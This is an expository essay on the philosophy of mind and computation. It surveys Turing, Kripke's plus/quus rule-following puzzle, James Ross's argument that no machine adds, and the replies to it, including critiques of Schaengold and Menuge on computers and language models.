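# Whether mechanical procedures can count as understanding or genuine formal reasoning

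## Procedures, functions and the example of plus and quus

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine that produces correct sums or valid proofs is adding and reasoning. Some hold that adding is an act of understanding, so a calculator only produces marks that people read as a sum. Others point out that people also add by following fixed steps, usually without thinking about why the steps work, and see no reason to say that the person is adding but the machine is not. The debate used to be about calculators and programs that search for proofs, but it now extends to language models, which learn from large bodies of text how to continue a passage and write out calculations and arguments in ordinary prose.

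### Functions, procedures and mechanisms

Mathematicians treat addition as a function, which assigns exactly one output to every possible input. The inputs here are pairs of whole numbers, so addition assigns 125 to 68 and 57, 4 to 2 and 2, and so on without end. The function does not specify how to find the output.

A procedure, or algorithm, is a finite list of steps that someone can carry out without insight. Most people learn column addition at school. To add 68 and 57 this way, you add 8 and 7 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 6, 5 and the carried 1 to get 12, write 2 and carry 1 into the hundreds. Another procedure is counting on, where you start at 68 and recite the next 57 number words, ending at "one hundred and twenty-five". This takes far longer but requires knowing only the order of the number words, not any sums. Counting objects can be about as simple. *Numbers and Propositions*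 (Soames, 2023) describes a child who has memorized a sequence of number words and pairs them off with the fingers someone is holding up; the last word she speaks gives the number of fingers. Column addition and counting on have almost no steps in common, but they compute the same function.

An electronic adder is a mechanism, a physical system whose parts and their interactions produce its behaviour. It typically holds each number as a row of high and low voltages, which engineers read as the 1s and 0s of binary notation. In binary, 68 is 1000100 and 57 is 0111001. For each column, a small circuit takes the two digits and any carry from the column to its right. Its sum output is 1 when an odd number of these inputs are 1, and its carry output is 1 when at least two are. Because 68 and 57 never have a 1 in the same binary column, the adder produces 1111101, which is 125, without carrying.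 The pupil working in tens carries twice.

People use the word "adding" for all of this, and the ambiguity causes confusion. Two philosophers can agree about every voltage in the circuit and about the table of additions but still disagree about whether the circuit computes the addition function by itself or only because engineers read high voltages as 1s.

### Turing's human computer

The technical sense of "mechanical" came from a study of how people compute, although the word seems to exclude people. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Alan Turing (1936) asked which processes a person can carry out in computing a number, and the "computer" he described was a human being with pencil and paper.

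Turing started with a clerk writing symbols on squared paper, as in a child's arithmetic book, and then removed everything the work didn't require. The clerk needs only one long strip of squares instead of a page. He needs only finitely many symbols, since with infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. He can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. For example, nobody can tell whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number without comparing them figure by figure. Turing also assumed, for much the same reason he limited the symbols, that only finitely many "states of mind" matter. The clerk's state of mind and the symbols he sees determine his next step, which is always small. He either changes a symbol or shifts his attention to squares a limited distance away, and in both cases his state of mind may change.

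Column addition fits this scheme well. The clerk works from right to left and only has to remember whether he is carrying. To add 68 and 57, he starts with no carry, sees 8 above 7, writes 5 and moves left, now carrying. He sees 6 above 5, writes 2 and moves left, still carrying. He then reaches an empty column, writes 1 and stops. There are a hundred possible pairs of digits and two states of mind, so 200 instructions, plus a few for blank squares, are enough for numbers of any length.

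Turing then described a machine that has one internal configuration for each of the clerk's states of mind and scans the squares that the clerk would look at. He concluded that it would compute whatever the clerk computes. He also offered a version of the argument that does not rely on states of mind. In this version, the clerk does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets all about it. He can still finish the job if he leaves a note each time on how to continue, and the note takes the place of the state of mind. Turing admitted that arguments like these rest in the end on intuition.

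Both sides of the later dispute can make something of this. If 200 instructions cover everything the clerk does in adding, nothing in the sequence of steps separates him from the machine that copies him. But Turing only counted states of mind and asked what each one leads to. Whether the clerk understands the work was no part of the question, and the forgetful clerk with his notes might complete a sum without knowing that it was one. (Somebody who did know presumably drew up the instructions, which is where a critic of machine understanding will want to look.)

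### Valid forms, and following a rule

Logic can be treated the same way. From "if the lamp is on, current is flowing" and "the lamp is on", it follows that current is flowing. This is an instance of modus ponens, the pattern that infers q from "if p then q" and p. It is valid because no way of filling in p and q makes both premises true and the conclusion false. Inferring p from "if p then q" and q is invalid. For example, if a number is divisible by 4 then it is even, and 6 is even, but 6 is not divisible by 4.

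Reasoning is formal when its correctness depends only on its form, as with modus ponens or the addition of numbers. Someone who doesn't know what p and q mean can still check the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q" by looking at the shapes of the sentences, and so can a machine. Turing observed that a machine could list all the provable formulae of a standard system of logic, but he also proved that no machine can decide for every formula whether it has a proof.

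A machine of that kind conforms to the rules of logic, in that it behaves as they require. Someone who follows a rule not only does what it requires but does so because of the rule, and can therefore be judged right or wrong by it. A child who has memorised "125" as the answer to "68 plus 57" conforms to addition when giving that answer, but may not be adding.

Mistakes show the difference more clearly than correct answers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who regularly fails to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith is following the rule for addition, 28 is wrong. But his answers exactly match a different function, the one computed by column addition without carrying, and by that standard they are correct. Calling 28 a mistake therefore requires something that determines which function Smith was supposed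 to be computing.

### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke asked what that something could be in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He drew the puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings and presented Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, without claiming that Wittgenstein would have approved of the wording.

Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57. (Everybody is in this position for some number, since nobody has done more than finitely many sums.) She now meets 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. By "plus", the sceptic suggests, she has meant another function all along, "quaddition" or "quus", which Kripke defined like this:

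x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Her past answers don't show whether she meant plus or quus by "+". She once said that 12 + 10 is 22, and 12 quus 10 is also 22. Even 56 + 56, the largest sum she could have done, is 112 on either function. So if she has always meant quus by "+" and wants to keep using it the same way, the right answer now is 5.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which "125" might be correct. It is the sum of 68 and 57 whatever anyone means by anything, but whether it is the right answer to a question containing the sign "+" depends on what the sign means. The sceptic questions only the second kind of correctness. The sceptic also grants the woman a perfect memory and access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour, so the puzzle is not about forgetting. Kripke thought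 the quus hypothesis wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, some fact about her must make it so, and the sceptic asks what that fact is.

The fact must settle how she ought to answer, since a fact about how she is likely to answer would leave open whether that answer is right. This is the difference between following a rule and conforming to one, applied to the plus sign. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, took this demand to be less strange than it sounds, because any meaningful word has conditions of correct use, and whatever gives the word its meaning must fix those conditions.

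She will probably say that she learnt addition as a rule, not from a list of examples. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles in one heap and y in another, pushes the heaps together, and counts them all. With 68 and 57 that gives 125, which seems to rule out quus. Kripke's sceptic replies that she has counted only finitely many heaps, so by "count" she may always have meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless it came from joining two heaps of which one had 57 or more things in it, in which case the answer is 5. All the counting she has ever done fits quounting too. Azzouni bases a version of the puzzle on a person counting objects, since children learn numbers that way and take several years to do so.

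The sceptic can also challenge column addition, even though its table has only 200 entries and she could have used every one of them. The table works only with an instruction to treat each new column, in each new sum, by the same table. She has followed that instruction only finitely many times, so the sceptic can read it as "by the same table, unless one of the numbers is 57 or more". A further rule about how to read the instruction would itself need interpreting. Either this goes on for ever, or it stops at a rule that nobody could misread, and then she must explain to the sceptic why nobody could misread it.

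Kripke considered other candidates, about ten in all. A mental image or distinctive feeling that accompanies adding does no more to fix the meaning than the sign itself, since one can interpret an image in more than one way. The greater simplicity of the addition hypothesis does not help either, because simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about a fact, and the question here is whether there is such a fact. Kripke also considered physical facts, such as how a person is disposed to answer or how a calculator is built, and many philosophers still defend answers of that type. The hardest reply to dismiss is that meaning addition is a basic state of mind that consists in nothing else. Kripke conceded that this might be irrefutable but called it desperate, because a state of a finite mind would somehow have to contain the answers to infinitely many sums, and nobody can explain how.

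Ted Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives the argument two premises. The first is that no facts about me determine that I mean addition rather than quaddition by "+". The second is that if no facts determine this, then it is not true that I mean addition rather than quaddition. The conclusion follows by modus ponens. The sceptic starts with past meanings only because the two speakers must understand each other now in order to talk, but if nothing fixed what "+" meant last year, nothing fixes it today. The same reasoning applies to words like "green" and "table", so the sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means by any word. Because the argument works by elimination, support for its first premise depends on how complete the list of candidate facts is and how strong the case is against each one. The argument applies to competent human adders as well as to machines.

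Kripke found the conclusion intolerable. In his sceptical solution, he gives up the search for a fact that fixes meaning and looks instead at when people may properly say that someone means addition. They may say it of Jones if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases, and if his wrong answers look like slips in a procedure they share (answering 5 to 68 + 57 would not). Agreement within a community thus justifies saying that Jones means addition, without any supporting fact about Jones alone. One objection, set out at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people can also meet or fail to meet the standard for saying "Jones means addition", and the sceptic has argued that nothing fixes such standards.

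Philosophers have taken three positions on what this means for machines. James Ross borrowed the quus example to argue that human thinking is definitely addition, while no physical process ever is. He concluded that no machine adds and that human adding is not wholly physical. Defenders of the procedural reply answer that humans are also finite, fallible systems that do arithmetic by carrying out procedures, so the argument either fails against machines or applies to people too. A third group requires more than procedure, such as a grasp of what the symbols mean or of why the conclusion follows, and holds that a wholly physical being could have it.

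## The argument that no machine adds or reasons validly

James Ross, who taught philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, held that no calculator has ever added two numbers, however good its answers. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argued for this on the way to a larger conclusion, that human thinking can't be wholly physical. He needed machines mainly as an example of something everybody agrees is physical. Feser (2013), who defends Ross, spelled out the steps in a blog post. Slightly simplified, they are:

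1. Adding and reasoning by modus ponens are determinate: each single act has one definite form, and no form incompatible with it.
2. No physical process is determinate in this way.
3. So no act of adding or of reasoning by modus ponens is wholly a physical process.
4. Machines are wholly physical.
5. So machines do not add or reason by modus ponens.
6. People do.
7. So people are not wholly physical.

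Steps 3, 5 and 7 follow from the others, and few people will want to deny 4 or 6 before they see where the argument leads, so the argument depends almost entirely on 1 and 2. The word "wholly" also matters, because Ross allows that thinking may need a physical medium, as a gesture needs a moving arm, and denies only that the physical part is all there is. The later book chapter *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* repeats the argument almost word for word and uses it to support the view that the principle of human life cannot perish by undergoing any change.

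In Ross's argument, a thought is determinate if there is a fact about which form or meaning it has, to the exclusion of others. The word is easy to confuse with "deterministic", but Feser (2017) points out in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* that it has nothing to do here with causes or free will. A calculator is deterministic, since its present state and the key you press fix what it does next. Ross still counts it as indeterminate, because he thinks nothing about it makes its operation addition rather than some other operation.

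### Why an act of adding needs one definite form

If you add 4 and 12 and write down 16, you haven't squared anything, even though 16 is a square number, whereas multiplying 4 by itself is squaring. Ross says the difference is in the form of what you did. Squaring works for every number, so you could have used another number instead of 4 and still been doing the same thing.

Modus ponens shows more clearly why Ross thinks the form must be definite. The inference from the lamp's being on to current flowing also fits a pattern like quus, one that agrees with modus ponens when the premises run to fewer than a billion words but otherwise yields the opposite of q. Nobody has ever reasoned from premises that long, so every modus ponens inference in history fits the deviant pattern too. But the deviant pattern, unlike modus ponens, sometimes leads from truth to falsehood. If nothing about your inference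 made it a case of modus ponens rather than the deviant pattern, then nothing made it valid, even though its conclusion was true. Ross concludes that coming close to modus ponens isn't enough, because being truth-preserving in every case, including cases nobody will ever meet, is a feature of the single act.

Any inference also fits some looser patterns. The lamp inference, for example, also has the invalid form "p, r, therefore q". Ross responds in a footnote that the inference need only definitely have some valid form. The rival patterns that matter are those like the billion-word pattern, which would make the inference a different way of reasoning.

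Nor does he expect anyone to be able to carry out every case. He can't do modus ponens in Portuguese, and some premises are too long for him to remember, but he treats these as accidental limits that leave the form of the thinking untouched. When he adds 11 and 11, he is doing what would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22, provided he made no mistake. He even allows that a wrong answer can come from real adding. A right answer can also come from something else. Ross imagines a device that goes to an address for each answer and hands it over in an envelope it never opens. It could match addition on every output without adding anything. He compares the list of inputs and outputs to the tail of a comet, which follows from the function but isn't the function. (By "function", then, Ross means the form by which inputs yield outputs, and not the mathematicians' pairing.)

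Peter Dillard, one of Ross's critics, objected roughly that all of this could be true of validity without validity being a feature of anyone's thinking. The pattern "if p then q; p; therefore q" is valid on paper whoever reads it. Feser replied that the laws of logic might hold regardless, but that unless thoughts have definite forms, no fact settles whether anyone's thoughts conform to a valid form or an invalid one. That seems a fair reply, because people who give an argument usually think that they have reasoned validly, and not only that a valid pattern exists somewhere. Ross also answers those who say that people, too, only simulate adding. He argues that nobody can state this without thinking definitely about addition.

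### A function that departs from addition after 10^40 years

Kripke's quus departs from addition at 57, so anyone with a calculator can key in 68 + 57 and see that it doesn't quadd. Ross gives an example that nobody could test. He defines a function, written (*), that matches addition until 10^40 years and then gives an answer 1 too high. In his printed formula the letter y seems to serve both as one of the two numbers and as the count of years. The idea is clearer with a separate letter t for the age of the universe when the machine gives its answer:

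x (*) y = x + y, if t is less than 10^40 years

x (*) y = x + y + 1, otherwise

Today, both functions give 125 for 68 + 57. After 10^40 years, addition would still give 125, but (*) would give 126. That is nearly 10^30 times the present age of the universe, about 1.4 × 10^10 years, and no calculator will last that long. Every output the machine ever produces is therefore correct for both functions. Ross took this idea partly from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to apply to things examined before some time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. An emerald examined before t is both green and grue.

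Ross argues that even an infinite run wouldn't settle which function a machine computes. Two functions can agree on every pair of even numbers and differ on some odd ones. A machine that received only even numbers would then produce infinitely many outputs that didn't determine which of the two it computed. Giving it odd numbers as well only changes which rival functions fit. The heart of the matter, according to Ross, is that excluding every rival would require the machine to produce every output it could ever have produced, which is impossible because a machine that spends a given second adding 2 and 2 can't also spend that second adding 3 and 3.

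He also argues that describing the machine more abstractly doesn't rule out the rival functions. Many philosophers of mind would say that adding can't be identical with the turning of gears, because then an electronic machine couldn't add. They identify it instead with a pattern of causes and effects that gears and circuits can share, a view known as functionalism. Ross answers that any such pattern among physical states fits addition and (*) equally well.

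This kind of indeterminacy is different from imprecision, although Ross makes the two easy to confuse by comparing adding machines with doors that are only roughly rectangular. A working adder matches two functions on every answer it gives, while a door doesn't match any perfect rectangle. Ross draws the distinction himself when he discusses falling bodies. Real objects only roughly obey the textbook law of free fall, since nothing falls to earth in a perfect vacuum or free of the pull of other bodies. But he says his point doesn't depend on this, because an object that did fall in a vacuum would satisfy some rival law just as well. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, relies more on imprecision. He holds that material things only ever approximate the pure functions we use to describe them, and he reads Ross's later book the same way. This argument is probably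 weaker for digital machines, because once we read an adder's voltages as 1s and 0s, an output of 1111101 for 68 + 57 is exactly the right answer.

The argument is hard to fault as a claim about outputs. But Premise 2 also requires that nothing else about the machine rules out the rival functions. A pocket calculator has no part that tracks the age of the universe, and most people will feel that this should matter. Ross insists that a physical process remains compatible with more than one function however minutely you describe its inner workings, but he gives much less argument for this than for the point about outputs, and Dillard, among others, disputes it.

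### From "indeterminate" to "not adding"

Ross agrees with Kripke's sceptic that nothing settles whether a machine adds or quadds, but draws a different conclusion. The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which of them it does, while Ross thinks it does neither. He argues that whatever counts as adding must be adding and not something incompatible with it, so a process that could equally be adding or quadding lacks something that each requires. For people, Ross starts from the premise that they do add, so something about them must settle that it is addition. If the physical facts can't settle this, he concludes, something that isn't physical must.

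Moving from "nothing settles which" to "neither" is sometimes a good inference. Suppose two friends agree to meet "at the bank", and nothing they said or thought settles whether they meant the river bank or the savings bank. Then they have agreed to meet at neither. The inference fails in other cases. For example, nothing settles exactly where a mountain ends, but it is still a mountain. Premise 1 requires an act to exclude the rivals in order to count as adding. If that is right, adding is like the agreement, so anyone who accepts premise 1 should probably grant Ross this step too.

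People also use "adds" more loosely, to mean that a machine gives the right answer in every case anyone will check. In that sense, a machine can conform to both addition and (*) without contradiction. Engineers who say that a circuit adds usually mean only this, and Ross does not dispute that claim.

Ross also explains why we say that machines add. He writes that a machine adds "the way puppets walk". A puppet's legs go through the motions of walking, and we call this walking because it looks like what we do. Similarly, we say a machine adds because it gets the results we get, "perhaps even more reliably than we do". He also compares the machine to a flight simulator, which trains pilots although nobody in it is flying. On Ross's view, a machine that never gave a wrong sum still wouldn't be adding, though a person who often made mistakes would be, so giving machines harder sums can't test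 his thesis.

The puppet comparison leaves it unclear why the machine should be simulating addition in particular, if what it does fits (*) equally well. Presumably this has to do with the people who build and use the machine, and Feser says so openly. He reports Kripke's point that an odd output counts as a malfunction only if we already know which program the machine is running. He adds that we would have to ask the programmer to find this out, because we can't tell from the machine's physical properties. The blog post *More on the Ross/Feser argument* (2013) objects that Ross never says anything like this or develops the comparison with puppets.

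For Ross, a calculator computes no function at all. Feser seems to allow that there is a right answer to whether it adds or quadds, but he thinks the answer depends on somebody's intentions. The calculator would then add only in a derived sense, much as ink on paper has meaning only because people use it to say things.

### Adding as a form of understanding

Ross contrasts adding with guessing, estimating, and "following a routine or algorithm". He says the adding he has in mind is a form of understanding. The device with the envelopes computes the addition function in the mathematician's sense, but Ross would apparently deny that it adds even if something settled that its function was addition and not (*). So he requires more than determinacy. The act must definitely be addition, and it must also come from an ability to think in a way that gives the sum for any numbers.

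Some people fail the second demand. Turing's clerk, who may not know that he is doing a sum, isn't adding on this view. A shopper who carries the 1 only because a teacher once told her to may not be adding either. Ross doesn't say how much everyday arithmetic would still count. He could say that someone who understands addition can use the column method as a tool, as she might use a calculator, and that her understanding makes the whole procedure count as adding.

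In a footnote, Ross gives an example where the column method taught in school fails. We can add 0.333… and 0.666…, with the digits going on for ever, and get 1. Column addition starts from the last digit, and these numbers don't have one. Someone who understands that the first number is a third and the second is two thirds can still add them. But the routine for adding fractions also gives the answer: 1/3 + 2/3 = 3/3 = 1. So the example shows only that adding isn't the same thing as the column method, while Ross needs to show that it is more than any routine.

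In his last footnote, he argues more briefly, without using quus, that machines do not add because addition applies only to numbers and machines process signals that represent numbers. But a woman doing a sum with pencil and paper also handles signs that represent numbers, so the argument depends on the further claim that her thinking operates on the numbers themselves.

Ross also argues that all thinking is definite in this way, including asserting, hoping and intending, but he admits this is harder to make convincing. Arithmetic and logic are his best cases because we can write down the rival forms exactly.

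### Feser on images and concepts

Kripke aimed his argument at minds as much as at machines. This seems to be a problem for Ross, who uses the argument to show that physical processes are indeterminate but says that thoughts are determinate. In much of his 2013 article, Feser tries to solve this problem.

Feser can grant Kripke that no image or feeling fixes what "plus" means and still hold that a concept does, because he distinguishes images from concepts, following the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. A mental picture of a polygon with 1,000 sides looks the same as a picture of one with 1,002, and both look like a circle, but we know exactly how the figures differ. Any triangle we picture also has a definite shape and size, whereas the concept of a triangle covers all triangles. For something like law, there may be nothing to picture except the word, which could have meant something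 else. Feser counts images, like sensations, as bodily.

Kripke objects that treating "meaning addition" as a basic state of mind is desperate. Feser replies that such a state seems mysterious only to someone who insists on explaining meaning in terms of something else. He distinguishes two kinds of sign. Smoke, a barber's pole and written words have a nature of their own and could have existed without meaning anything. A concept, on his view, has no nature apart from what it is about, so the sceptic cannot separate it from its meaning and reinterpret it. Feser adds that some signs of this second kind must exist, because if every sign needed others to explain it, as each word in a dictionary does, the explaining would never end.

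These points are strong evidence against the idea that thoughts are pictures in the head, but weaker evidence against the idea that they are physical. A row of ten switches can represent 1,000 as 1111101000 and 1,002 as 1111101010, which are clearly distinct patterns. Feser would answer that the switches represent 1,000 only by convention. That is true, but his argument then depends on what gives any sign its meaning rather than on the sharpness of concepts. The point about dictionaries shows at most that some signs don't get their meaning from further signs. To conclude that those signs are immaterial, he still needs premise 2.

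Feser also defends Ross against an objection that the historian of philosophy Robert Pasnau raised to a similar argument in Aquinas. Pasnau objected to inferring features of a thought from features of what it is about. Someone who thinks about a red sports car doesn't have a red thought. Likewise, addition may be perfectly definite, but it doesn't follow that thinking about addition is. Feser answers that Ross never reasons this way, because he claims separately that the thoughts themselves are definite. This clears Ross of the fallacy, but it also means that the definiteness of addition doesn't support premise 1. The premise has to rest on the point about validity and on the claim that nobody can coherently deny it.

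### The missing integer

Schaengold's essay *Computers Can't Do Math* (Plough, 2024) brought the argument to a wider readership. Schaengold asks you to imagine a first-grade friend called Saul, who gets good marks in single-digit addition and then tells you that 40 plus 40 is 67, and so is 50 plus 50. You would realise that Saul had never been adding, even when he got the answers right. The essay credits Kripke with showing that machines are all like Saul, but Kripke's sceptic treats people and machines alike. Ross, whom the essay also quotes, is the one who concludes that only machines fall short.

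Schaengold also offers more practical evidence, the number 16,777,217. Computers often store numbers as 32-bit floats, a binary version of scientific notation that keeps 24 significant binary digits and a power of two. This format can represent every whole number up to 2^24, which is 16,777,216. The next whole number in binary is a 1, twenty-three 0s and another 1, which makes 25 digits, so the last 1 doesn't fit. A computer that adds 1 to 16,777,216 in this format will normally round the result back to 16,777,216. Schaengold argues that if people did arithmetic like this, we could skip a whole number between 5 and 6 every time we counted and never know.

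The rounding has nothing to do with indeterminacy. A computer that answers 16,777,216 has given the wrong sum, and we can say exactly where and why it went wrong. On Ross's argument, a machine without this gap wouldn't be adding either, and he says explicitly that the size of the numbers is accidental to whether someone is adding. Some computer number formats don't have the gap. A common format for whole numbers also uses 32 bits and holds every one of them from 0 to 4,294,967,295. Arbitrary-precision software stores a number as a list of pieces and lengthens the list as needed, so only the available memory limits the number's size. One gigabyte is enough for a number more than two billion digits long.

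For the other example, Schaengold invites readers to type 999,999,999,999,999 minus 999,999,999,999,998 into Google to see how hazardous such sums are for a computer. But a 64-bit float keeps 53 binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2^53, or 9,007,199,254,740,992, which is about nine times as large as either number in the example. Both numbers are therefore stored exactly, and the subtraction gives 1. If a search engine gets it wrong, the fault is in its software, not, as Schaengold claims, in the nature of computing with finite memory.

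Schaengold concedes that computers don't store all numbers as 32-bit floats, but argues more generally that every digital computer has some integers it can't represent, and that for all the computer knows, these might include single digits. The first part is true of anything with a finite memory, including people, who can't hold a billion-digit number in mind. The second part doesn't follow, because exact whole-number arithmetic leaves out only numbers that are too big, and even in the 32-bit float format, the first positive integer that can't be represented is 16,777,217.

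The essay predicts that every AI on a digital computer will have blind spots. Its example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a word that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, treated as "distribute", though Schaengold grants that floats probably had nothing to do with it. The prediction may well be right, since finite systems of any kind are likely to handle some inputs badly, but that doesn't settle whether they add.

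One part of Schaengold's case survives, and it comes from the same subtraction. Most people see at once that the answer is 1, because the two numbers differ only in the last digit and the problem reduces to 9 minus 8. Schaengold doesn't remember being taught this shortcut, but can see that it is valid. It works because both numbers are 999,999,999,999,990 plus a single digit, and the large part cancels. Someone who knows this will also see why the trick needs care at the other end of a number. In 57 minus 47 you can drop the matching 7s, but then 5 minus 4 stands for 10, not 1. As Schaengold admits, a programmer can give a computer the shortcut, and the computer will then conform to it. But Schaengold claims that people recognise the method as a good one.

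That claim is close to Ross's demand for understanding. It doesn't depend on floating-point numbers, and it hardly depends on quus. Machines might meet that demand, since a program can prove by simple algebra that (c + 9) − (c + 8) = 1 whatever number c is. Anyone who still wants to distinguish people from machines here has to hold that checking a proof line by line is different from seeing why it works.

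Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, makes a similar demand of language models. He accepts that a model trained on enough text can find modus ponens and may be able to check whether other reasoning complies with it. He thinks it lacks insight, which he defines as understanding why something is true. For modus ponens, a short proof shows why by going through the four ways p and q can be true or false.

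Menuge first argues that the model is right only by accident, like someone who reads the correct time off a stopped clock, because the same training on fallacious text would have given it a fallacious rule. But students depend on good textbooks too, and it is no accident that people who write down arguments often reason validly. Second, he argues that retraining on bad arguments would soon make the model lose the rule, while a student who had followed the proof would hold on to it through months of bad arguments. But retraining changes the mechanism itself, which is more like altering the student's brain than arguing with her. A fairer test would present the bad arguments to the model in conversation and see whether it still followed the rule. Third, he argues that the model processes strings of characters without knowing what any of them refers to. If that is right, it would be enough on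 its own, and John Searle, whom Menuge cites for it, argued for much the same claim without appealing to a soul.

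## The reply that human arithmetic is procedural too

Defenders of the procedural reply say that Ross holds machines to a standard that people would also fail. People are finite, make systematic mistakes, and do most sums by steps they learnt at school. So whatever leaves open which function a machine computes applies equally to human behaviour and human brains. Defenders conclude that either people and machines both add or neither does.

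### Human limits and human mistakes

Most sums are too large for anyone to attempt. A woman who read two digits a second for 80 years, without sleeping, would read about five billion digits, so she could never finish reading a longer number, let alone add it to another. Only finitely many of the infinitely many possible sums are short enough for her.

Kripke used this against the proposal that what she means by "+" depends on her dispositions, that is, on how she would answer if asked. Her dispositions include answering 125 to 68 + 57 even if nobody ever asks her, but they too cover only finitely many sums. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it agrees with addition on every sum she is able to do and gives 5 for all the others. Everything she has said or would say then fits both functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the finitude problem. A pocket calculator has the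 same problem, with a lower limit. Ross's function (*), which departs from addition only after 10^40 years, also fits every answer any person will ever give.

Ross thinks the size of a sum is accidental to adding it, and he argues in a footnote that finitude supports his view. If a brain can be in only finitely many states, enough for perhaps 10^140 different thoughts, then there are infinitely many theorems of arithmetic we couldn't understand, because we would have no brain states for them. Ross denies that there are any such theorems, if we ignore accidents like our intelligence and the way a theorem is presented. He concludes that the brain can't be the organ of thought in the way the eye is the organ of sight.

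But ignoring accidents helps the case for machines just as much. Turing's clerk can add numbers of any length with about 200 instructions, if we ignore his lifespan and supply of paper. A machine with the same instructions can do every sum he can, if we also ignore wear and memory limits. Ross would answer that a person's act already has the form of addition, so the limits only stop the person from finishing. But the machine's act might have that form too, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

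Mistakes cause a similar difficulty. If dispositions determine what people mean by "+", then Smith, who never carries, is right to answer 28 to 19 + 19 and 52 to 27 + 35. A calculator with a broken carry circuit would give the same answers. We call the calculator faulty because of what its makers built it to do, and Smith wrong because of what his teachers taught him or what he is trying to do.

Two readers argued about this in the comments on a Feser blog post. One said that if adding allows for mistakes, then it covers a range of performances and isn't as definite as Ross needs. The other answered that they are mistakes only by the standard of strict addition, so strict addition must be what the person intended. The second reader is right that a mistake needs a standard, but the calculator's 28 is also a mistake by the standard of strict addition. The second reader still needs to show that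 Smith's standard comes from something in Smith that no machine could have. Philosophers have tried to solve both problems by picking out the dispositions that matter, and a solution that worked for Smith might well work for the calculator.

### Hilda and the calculator

The physicist Robert Oerter put the procedural reply to Feser in a series of blog posts. He imagined a woman called Hilda who can add. He said that Ross's argument applies to her just as it does to a computer, and that Ross therefore contradicts himself when he says that she adds and the computer doesn't.

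Feser answered that Oerter had assumed what he needed to prove. Ross's premises imply only that purely physical things can't add. Both sides agree that computers are purely physical, but their dispute is about whether Hilda is. Ross starts from the claim that she adds and concludes that she isn't purely physical, rather than assuming it.

Feser is right that Ross doesn't contradict himself. Ross even agrees with Oerter about Hilda's behaviour and her brain. If a human being were only a physical object, he writes, nothing would determine which program it was running, because it wouldn't be running any. But the opponent can also avoid assuming anything about Hilda in advance, by setting out the claims that cause the trouble:

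- People add.
- People are wholly physical.
- Adding is determinate, so that an act of adding excludes every rival function.
- No physical process is determinate in that way.

At least one of these claims must be false. Ross rejects the second. Someone who finds it more credible than one of the others can argue just as validly that, because Hilda is a physical organism, a claim Ross accepts is false. Defenders of the procedural reply argue this way, but they don't all reject the same claim.

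### Three versions of the reply

Those who say that both people and machines add can defend this by loosening what adding requires. On a loose standard, someone adds if she reliably gets sums by a method that would keep giving sums if she had more time and paper. Hilda and her calculator both meet this standard. But we also want to say that 5 is the wrong answer to sums nobody will ever do, and the loose standard doesn't explain why, since a person who meant quus instead of plus would meet it too. The alternative is to keep Ross's strict standard and look for something physical that rules out rival functions such as quus. Finding it would make his premise about physical processes false.

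Others say that people and machines both only approximate addition. No drawn triangle has perfectly straight sides, but drawn triangles are close enough for building roofs. Addition might be a similar ideal that Hilda and the calculator approach but don't reach. This view treats human and machine limits alike. It fits Smith quite well, since 28 is 10 short of the right answer, but it fits Hilda less well, because her 125, like an electronic adder's, is exactly right. For her, "approximates" must mean that her answers match addition over a limited range. They also match the redefined quus over that range, so it is unclear why addition should be the ideal she approximates.

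The American philosopher Daniel Dennett used the slogan "competence without comprehension" for what he saw as similar discoveries by Darwin and Turing. Natural selection produces well-designed animals without understanding what it is doing, and Turing's machine does arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. He held that comprehension comes in degrees and is made up of competences, so that a system with enough of them, suitably organised, understands even though no single part of it does.

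This explains why a calculator seems mindless. It adds 68 and 57 to get 125 and can do nothing more with the answer. Hilda can count out the sum in marbles, check it by taking 57 away from 125, and see that 5 must be wrong because it is less than 68. She can explain why she carries the 1. She also knows that two friends with £68 and £57 can afford something that costs £120. Each of these abilities might be a procedure, and together they might be all there is to understanding addition. If so, the calculator understands next to nothing, a child who can only recite sums understands slightly more, and Hilda understands a good deal.

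Someone who holds this view can agree with Ross that adding, as Hilda does it, takes more than producing the right output. But Kripke's sceptic can invent rival interpretations of the other abilities too. If "counting" might have meant quounting, "taking away" might have meant something equally strange that fits with it. More abilities give the sceptic more to fit, but they don't exclude every rival. The natural response is that understanding never required excluding them all, which means rejecting Ross's claim that adding is determinate. Anyone who gives this response must still explain what makes Hilda's reasoning valid, since Ross's best argument for determinacy was based on validity.

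### Ross on denying that anyone adds

In a section called "Retreat from people", Ross discusses the view that people only approximate addition. He says the drawbacks of this view are "astronomical", and his main objection is that nobody can state it coherently. To say that we only approximate addition, you have to define addition. Defining a function means thinking of that function and not a rival, so the definition is itself a determinate thought of the kind you say people never have.

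He thinks the denial must be just as definite. To convince himself that he only simulates recognising that two right triangles with equal sides are congruent, he has to deny that specific recognition, and an indeterminate judgement wouldn't deny anything in particular.

An opponent might make the weaker claim that, for all we know, we are only simulating addition. Ross answers that this could mean two things. It could mean that we sometimes add without knowing it, in which case we do sometimes add, which is all he needs. Or it could mean that we are wrong every time we feel sure we are adding. Then the same doubt applies to asserting, questioning, objecting and even castling in chess, so the opponent can't be sure of having disputed Ross's conclusion.

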